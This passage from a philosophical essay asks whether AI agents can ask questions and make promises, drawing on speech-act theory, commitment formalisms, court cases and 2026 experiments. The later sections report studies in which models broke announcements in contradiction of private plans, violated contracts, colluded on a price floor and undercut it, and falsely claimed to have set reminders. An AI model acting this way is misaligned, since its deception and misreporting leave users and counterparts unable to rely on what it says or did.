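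Williams and Bayne draw part of their evidence from the internal workings of language models. Researchers found a pattern of activity in two of Meta's Llama models that tracked whether statements were true, and by shifting it they got the models to treat false statements as true. Other researchers found states that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and could start or interrupt the task by altering those states. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states function partly as intentions do. The resemblance is limited, because a state that makes a model produce opposites doesn't give the model a purpose in telling them to anyone.

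Green and Michel had already objected that it makes no sense to perform a speech act "in part, or to some degree". This is persuasive for bets, since the loser either owes the money or doesn't, but less so for the toddler. Her parents learn from her that she went to the zoo, and they would correct her if she had gone to a farm, but there needn't be a day on which she first asserted something. The trouble with the term "proto-asserter" is that it covers very different cases. The toddler has few words but badly wants her parents to know about the zoo, while a chatbot may have an enormous vocabulary and no such wish. For anyone who thinks that assertion depends on intention, the wish matters much more than the vocabulary.

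### Wanting to be told

Someone who asks a question lacks some information. When Nina asks her landlord where the stopcock is, she doesn't know, wants to know, and is trying to get him to tell her. An examiner who asks for the date of a battle knows the date, but she doesn't know whether the pupil does. Someone who says "Who cares?" usually doesn't want an answer, so he isn't really asking.

The attempt also has to be open, as in Grice's account of telling. If Nina says "I suppose the stopcock is in the attic", hoping the landlord will correct her, she may find out where it is without having asked.

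When a firm's online form has a box marked "date of birth", the firm is asking the customer's age through the form, much as the father asked for flour through his daughter. The firm is asking because it wants to know her age. The form itself neither needs nor wants the information. It will not proceed if she leaves the box empty, but it would accept an invented date as easily as a real one.

ELIZA printed questions such as "Can you think of a specific example?", but it used the answers only to select its next line. Weizenbaum didn't want to know the answers either, so nobody was asking his secretary anything, however sincerely she answered. A scripted chatbot that asks for a booking number and then finds the flight is a little closer to asking, because it needs the right answer. But if the customer says that she has lost the number, the script just repeats the question. It has no other way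 of finding the flight, and it can't recognize her reply as a reason to look for one.

Suppose a manager tells a language agent to write a report on the first quarter's sales. The agent finds the figures for January and February but not for March. It searches the other folders, then writes to the accountant, "Where is the March file?" He replies that it is in the archive. The agent looks there, finds only the figures for March of the previous year, and writes back to ask for this year's. On a functional account of wanting and intending, the agent is asking a question, because it lacks information that its plan requires and is openly trying to get it from someone who is likely to have it.

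Tiehen would say that the agent has no idea that the accountant knows anything. Its choice of the accountant over the receptionist is some evidence that it does have this idea, though it may only have learned that words about sales figures occur with words about accountants. To test this, an experimenter could have the accountant mention that he has just handed all his files to a colleague called Priya, and see whether the agent then writes to her.

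The agent might also ask for files out of habit, because its training rewarded asking whether or not it needed them. To check this, the experimenter could put the March file in the right folder from the start. The agent then shouldn't ask for it. If the file turns up while the agent is waiting for a reply, it should tell the accountant there's no need to look for it. And if the manager decides that the report only needs to cover January and February, the agent should stop trying to get the March file.

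If the agent behaves in all these ways, it is hard to treat its question as the manager's. She may have authorised it to ask for whatever it needs, but she doesn't know that the March file is missing.

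## Promises

Suppose the agent that asked for the March file also tells the accountant, "I'll send you the finished report by Friday." If he arranges his week around this and no report comes, he has a complaint against someone. He would have no such complaint if the agent had only predicted that the report would be ready. Baker thought computers couldn't make promises because they had no intentions, so it matters which intention a promise requires.

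### Intending to do it and intending to owe it

Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, gave nine conditions for making a sincere promise. If Nina promises her landlord that she will paint the kitchen, they are roughly as follows:

1. She and the landlord can communicate normally. They share a language, they are conscious of what they are doing, and nobody is joking, acting or under threat.
2. She expresses the thought that she will paint the kitchen.
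3. This is a future act of her own. She can't promise to have painted it already, or that her brother will paint it.
4. The landlord would rather she painted it than not, and she believes this.
5. It isn't obvious to both of them that she would paint it anyway.
6. She intends to paint it.
7. She intends her words to put her under an obligation to paint it.
8. She intends the landlord to believe that conditions 6 and 7 hold, by recognising from her words that she wants him to believe it.
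9. By the rules of their language, her words are the right ones for making such a promise.

Searle calls condition 6 the sincerity condition and condition 7 the essential condition. Nina would still have promised if she had said "I promise" only to get the landlord off the phone, just as the man who borrows money with no intention of repaying it still makes a promise. Searle therefore weakens condition 6 to cover insincere promises too, requiring only that Nina intend her words to make her *responsible* for intending to paint. This explains why it would be absurd for her to say, "I promise to paint it, but I don't intend to."

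Searle keeps condition 7, which requires the speaker to intend to bind himself by what he says. His example is Mr Pickwick, whose landlady in Dickens's novel mistakes a remark about hiring a servant for a proposal of marriage. Pickwick didn't intend to bind himself, so in Searle's view he promised nothing. The jury finds against him anyway and awards her £750.

Ogleznev argues in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?* that an insincere promise isn't a promise. Suppose Nina says "I promise to paint the kitchen" to her landlord without intending to do it. If Ogleznev were right and she left it unpainted, the landlord could complain only that she had deceived him. But if she changed her mind and painted it, we would naturally say that she had kept her promise, so there must have been one to keep.

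A machine could therefore promise to do something without intending to do it, as long as it intended to take on an obligation. That may be harder for a machine than intending to act. A dog, for example, can intend to dig up a bone but can hardly intend to become obliged to do so.

On a functional account, a machine's later behaviour would show whether it had intended to take on an obligation. When the doctor cancelled the test, the hospital robot was free to drop its intention to deliver the blood sample, because it no longer had a reason to deliver it. Suppose the robot has also promised a nurse to bring clean linen by three, and made the promise only because the trip to the laboratory would take it past the linen room. If the doctor cancels the trip, the robot loses its reason for going that way, but it is still obliged to bring the linen. A robot that had intended to bind itself would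 fetch the linen anyway or ask the nurse to release it from the promise.

A binding promise also takes more than saying the right words. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* (Liberman, 2015) explains that a promise creates no obligation unless the speaker is morally responsible, which rules out toddlers, and aware of what she is doing. The promised act must be at least partly within her control, so a diver who has already left the board can't bind herself by promising to hit the water.

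The robot differs from the diver, even though a machine's program or training determines what it will do. The robot brings the linen only if it has the goal of bringing it, whereas the diver hits the water whatever she wants. Moral responsibility is the more serious obstacle, and how much of it a promisor needs depends on why promises are binding.

### Four explanations of the obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) divides theories of promissory obligation into four main kinds. The robot that promises linen by three would have to meet rather different requirements under each.

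Joseph Raz and David Owens hold that promising is a normative power, an ability to change what one is obliged to do by declaring that one is changing it. Owens thinks this power serves people's desire to have authority over one another's actions for its own sake. Nina's promise gives her landlord a new right to require her to paint. So the robot would need some authority over its own conduct that it could give to the nurse. If the hospital's staff can already order it to do whatever they like, its promise gives her no new authority. If the hospital lets it arrange its own afternoons, it can give her authority over them, but only because the hospital has lent it that authority.

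Raz's version leaves more room for machines, because he says that institutions as well as people can have such powers if having them is valuable. A hospital can bind itself even though it has no feelings. Its power to promise is presumably valuable because of what it does for patients, staff and suppliers. One could defend a robot's power to promise in the same way, since it would help nurses plan their afternoons. It is less clear that the robot itself would owe the linen, since the nurses would be just as well off if the hospital owed it.

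John Rawls thought that promises exist only within a social practice, as home runs exist only within baseball. The practice has a rule that whoever says "I promise" in the right circumstances must do what she said. She has a duty to follow the rule if the practice is just and she has voluntarily accepted its benefits, because otherwise she would be free riding on everyone who keeps their word. The robot would have to be accepted as a participant in the practice, and people could accept it, as they let computers enter chess tournaments. It is harder to show that the robot would have the duty, because a sceptic will say that only the hospital benefits when porters and nurses trust the robot.

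According to expectation theories, a promise binds because of what it leads the other person to expect. Roughly, Thomas Scanlon holds that if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, you must do it unless she agrees otherwise or you have some special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker. A robot can get a nurse to rely on it, but people also rely on bus timetables, which don't make promises. Scanlon also requires that the speaker know what the listener wants and intend to reassure her, so the robot would need some understanding of her mind.

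Theories on which a promise binds by raising expectations have trouble with people whom nobody believes any more. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. On these theories, he seems to owe nothing when he promises again, which is hard to accept. Chatbots could likewise have fewer obligations as people learned not to rely on what chatbots say they will do.

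For Margaret Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment. The robot and the nurse would each have to openly express readiness to commit together to a plan in which the robot brings the linen, and each would have to know that the other had done so. They would then share something like a single will about the linen. Of the accounts of promising, this one requires a machine to understand other people the most, because the robot has to treat the plan as belonging to both of them and not only to itself.

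Liberman proposes another explanation, which suits machines better than most. In her view, a promise expresses a resolution, a serious intention that the speaker will stick to even when she doesn't feel like it. Resolving to do something already commits you to doing it, and the promise inherits that commitment. A language agent that sticks to its plans despite pressure and distraction has at least part of what a resolution involves. But it still doesn't meet Liberman's requirement of moral responsibility just by sticking to a plan.

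### Winograd and Flores against computer commitments

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU but had become a critic of that kind of research by 1986, when he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. In a passage reproduced in *Creativity And Commitment*, they write that "a computer can never enter into a commitment", although it can convey its designers' commitments. They argue that we treat other people as responsible beings, not merely rational ones. They think even making a true statement depends on being able to commit oneself, so their claim covers assertion as well as promising.

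Winograd and Flores did argue that computers could help people keep track of the commitments they make to one another, according to *Winograd and Flores wrote this in 1984. Have things changed much?* (2017). Flores's company sold an email program, the Coordinator, that had users label their messages as requests, offers or promises and showed them which were still outstanding.

This passage doesn't support the word "never" well enough. Companies aren't human beings, yet they enter into commitments every day. Winograd and Flores could answer that a company commits itself only through people who can take responsibility. That is a good reason to look for the people behind a computer's promise, but it doesn't show that no machine could ever take responsibility itself.

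### A purchase between two programs

Computer scientists who wanted programs to do business with one another instead studied social commitments, which one party owes another and which exist regardless of what either party is thinking. In *Commitments for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Singh distinguishes these from the kind that Cohen and Levesque defined, which is one agent's commitment to its own course of action. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* states that commitments are evaluated "in the world, not in the mind of any agent", unless they are about someone's state of mind.

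Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

which means that the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for sample tubes, and the sales agent offers 500 tubes by Friday if the hospital pays £40 by Wednesday. This creates

C(Seller, Buyer, £40 paid by Wednesday, 500 tubes delivered by Friday)

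The commitment then changes as things happen:

| Event | What becomes of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller makes its offer on Monday | It exists, but is conditional on payment |
| The buyer pays on Tuesday | It is detached, so the seller now owes the tubes outright |
| The tubes arrive on Thursday | The seller has discharged it |

In the life cycle that *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes, the commitment expires if the buyer doesn't pay in time. The seller can end the commitment by cancelling before the buyer pays, but cancelling afterwards violates it. The buyer may also release the seller, perhaps after finding a box of tubes in a cupboard. If the seller delegates the job to a warehouse's agent, that agent becomes the new debtor, but in Singh's version the seller remains ultimately responsible.

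All this could happen between two programs that only update a shared database, so it might seem to be bookkeeping rather than promising. The lack of any intention to deliver doesn't settle the matter, because Nina didn't intend to deliver either when she made her insincere promise. But the record also leaves out condition 7, since it lists the seller as a debtor whether or not the seller meant to become one.

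How the seller uses the record matters. Suppose that on Wednesday another hospital offers £90 for the same 500 tubes, which are the last in stock. One sales agent accepts because its decision-making part never consults the record. Another consults it and refuses. When a burst pipe ruins the tubes that night, this second agent tells the buyer at once, tries to find tubes elsewhere and offers a refund. Liberman points out that even someone with a good excuse for breaking a promise owes the other person an explanation or some other amends. The second agent behaves as if it accepts this. On a functional account, it has a state that plays much of the role of an intention to be bound, and most of what it does goes beyond bookkeeping.

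The buyer is also a machine, which may be a problem because many theories require the recipient of a promise to accept it or rely on it. However, Nick Leonard argues that we can owe it to small children to keep our promises to them even if they are too young to rely on us. A purchasing agent that cancels its other enquiries because it expects the tubes arguably relies on the seller more than such a child does. In any case, the agent is buying for a hospital that wants the tubes.

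### Who owes what when a chatbot promises

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about flights. The chatbot told him that he could book at the normal price and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

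Moffatt won because the airline had carelessly given him false information that he reasonably relied on. A misprinted leaflet could have led to the same result, so the ruling doesn't show that the chatbot, or even the airline, had promised anything.

The law of automated contracts is similar on who is bound. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact as national law. Under it, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, what an automated system does counts as the act of whoever uses it for that purpose. So the supplier owes the hospital its tubes, even if nobody at the supplier has heard of the order. But if the sales agent offers 500 tubes for four pence, the hospital can't rely on the offer under the model law if the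 supplier couldn't reasonably have expected it and the hospital should have realised that.

Courts sometimes still have to ask what someone knew. In a case that Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the losing side said that the other must have known it was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the program did only what he had written. That approach works for fixed rules but would work less well for a language agent, because no programmer writes its offers.

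A promise written by a machine can also bind its user. If Nina lets her email assistant send promises in her name, and it tells her landlord that she will paint on Saturday, he can reasonably hold her to it. He may not know that a machine wrote the email. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, presents this as a dilemma. If speech acts require a speaker's intention, and we can't tell which emails have a human author, we can no longer treat any emailed promise, order or job offer as genuine unless we know who wrote it. If we keep treating them all as genuine, we have to accept that speech acts don't require a speaker's intention.

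Cousens accepts the second option. He suggests that an utterance counts as a promise because of how it changes the "conversational score", the running record of what people in a conversation have established. This resembles Singh's commitments, and it explains why the landlord can treat the email as a promise without finding out how Nina wrote it. But a score can include the fact that somebody owes the landlord a painted kitchen without specifying whether Nina or her software owes it. One could also keep the traditional view in this case by saying that the relevant intention is Nina's decision to let the assistant write on her behalf.

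When a chatbot makes a promise of its own, it is harder to identify anyone who is obliged to keep it. Suppose a companion chatbot promises a widower that it won't mention his wife again, but mentions her the next evening. The firm that runs the chatbot didn't make the promise and may never learn of it. The widower feels he has a complaint, and he would naturally address it to the chatbot.

Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxy accounts, on which the chatbot speaks for somebody else, can't deal with such cases. A promise gives the recipient a claim on the speaker, so there is a responsibility gap if nobody answers to the recipient for it. Löhr thinks responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak and we are badly mistaken about what they produce, or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

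There was no gap for Moffatt, because he could sue the airline. In the widower's case, most plausibly nobody owes him silence about his wife. The firm may still owe him something, because it sold him a product that outputs "I promise" but doesn't retain what was promised. That is a duty not to mislead him, and the firm could fulfil it by stopping the chatbot from making promises, without having to keep the one he was given.

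### Announcements in games

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do what they have announced. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish is worth $5 to the diner and costs $2, while an expensive one is worth $10 and costs $8. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16 and everyone pays $3.20, so she gains $6.80 and the others only $1.80. A diner can therefore gain more by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive", but if everyone orders the expensive dish, each gains only $2.

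In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on six games of this kind, each played once. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would harm the group.

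These figures are weak evidence about promising, because the models hadn't chosen the announcements and, by Searle's conditions, hadn't made promises. The experimenters told each model what it had announced and instructed it to maximise its own payout. When a model departed from the announcement, its written reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of doing so.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five copies of the same model played ten rounds together. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose what to do. The share of announcements that each model broke depended heavily on the game:

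| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

In the games with the highest rates, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted a private plan that the model then followed. On Searle's account, those announcements were insincere if the written plans reflect what guided the models. But a high rate doesn't always mean betrayal. In the diners' game, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off. Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round of that game and only 6% in the second.

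Announcements in these games carried no penalty and bound nobody, so breaking one may be closer to bluffing at poker than to breaking a promise. Shi and his colleagues also warn against using their rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between agents, defines broken commitments even more broadly. An agent that says it is "leaning toward" one resource and then chooses another can count as having abandoned an agreement, but Nina wouldn't have promised anything by saying she was leaning towards green.

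Contracts are a better test, because both sides have agreed to be bound. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had agents negotiate contracts and then carry them out, and found that they chose to violate them when convenient. Prohibiting violations, or having the agents deal with each other repeatedly, made this less common but often substantially reduced the agents' gains. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a similar incident in a simulated market, where GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Real firms that fix prices break the law, so the rivals had little claim to have this agreement kept.

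### Who can let an agent off

A promisor also has to know who she owes the promise to, because only that person, or someone acting for them, can release her from it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in simulated workplace chats. In a typical case, Alice asks an assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. The assistant should drop the booking if Alice, or a colleague she has named to decide for her, then cancels the request, but not if any other colleague does.

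Without instructions about who could cancel a promise, the six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still carried out 69% of the promises that the recipient had cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. Larger models were too quick to drop promises. When an unauthorised colleague told them to, Qwen3.8-27B dropped 89% and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 83%. Some models also forgot promises that nobody had cancelled. The share they failed to carry out ranged from 8% to 64%, though part of this came from a task whose instructions left out a necessary detail.

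A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise helped the larger models most. After reading it, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise because an unauthorised person said it could, and it usually checked with the person it had promised. So it could apply the rule, but it hadn't treated the promise as Alice's to cancel until this was explained. A person who needed that explanation would have only a weak understanding of promising.

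Wei and colleagues also had the models keep a ledger of their commitments. Four of the five models tested with the ledger stopped carrying out promises that the other person had cancelled. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49% to 83% when it had both the instructions and the ledger. These models were much worse at keeping promises without the ledger, though recording commitments may not be enough to make them promises.

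### Memory and a lasting promisor

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" often won't be running tomorrow unless the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call such a promise an empty commitment, because nothing in the system could carry it out. They gave models 293 requests to do something later, such as remind the user to pay the rent. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their replies, either by making an empty promise or by claiming to have already set the reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, and mostly declined or asked for more information instead.

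When the small models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them that they ran only when a user wrote to them cut their failures nearly in half. The same information made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. In those cases, the usual failure was to promise a reminder without setting one, which every model sometimes did, including GPT-6.1 Sol. A model that does this has usually done nothing towards keeping the promise, whereas a person who says "I'll remind you" and writes nothing down may still remember.

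A person has to remember a promise to keep it, but is still bound by it after forgetting it. When J. Johnson lost his memory in Vermont, he was still bound by the promises he had made in New York, and the people he had made them to could have demanded that he keep them if they had found him. He was bound because he was still the same man. When a chatbot makes a promise, "I" may refer to the weights, the conversation or the character. If it promises a report on Friday, whichever of these "I" refers to must still exist on Friday to owe the report then.

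A language agent with stored files is better able to keep a promise. Suppose the firm that runs Alice's assistant replaces its language model on Wednesday with a newer one, which reads the ledger and books her room. It seems natural to say that the assistant kept its promise, as a shop does when it honours an order taken by someone who has since left. The files, tools and role last as an organisation, and the model is more like a member of its staff.

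Copying raises a problem that people never face when they make promises. If the firm starts a second copy of the assistant from the same files, both copies have a record of the promise to Alice. Both might book a room, or each might leave it to the other. The firm could prevent this by numbering the copies and recording the promise under only one number. But a copy that had its own number wrong would make the same mistake as the renumbered robot in the warehouse.
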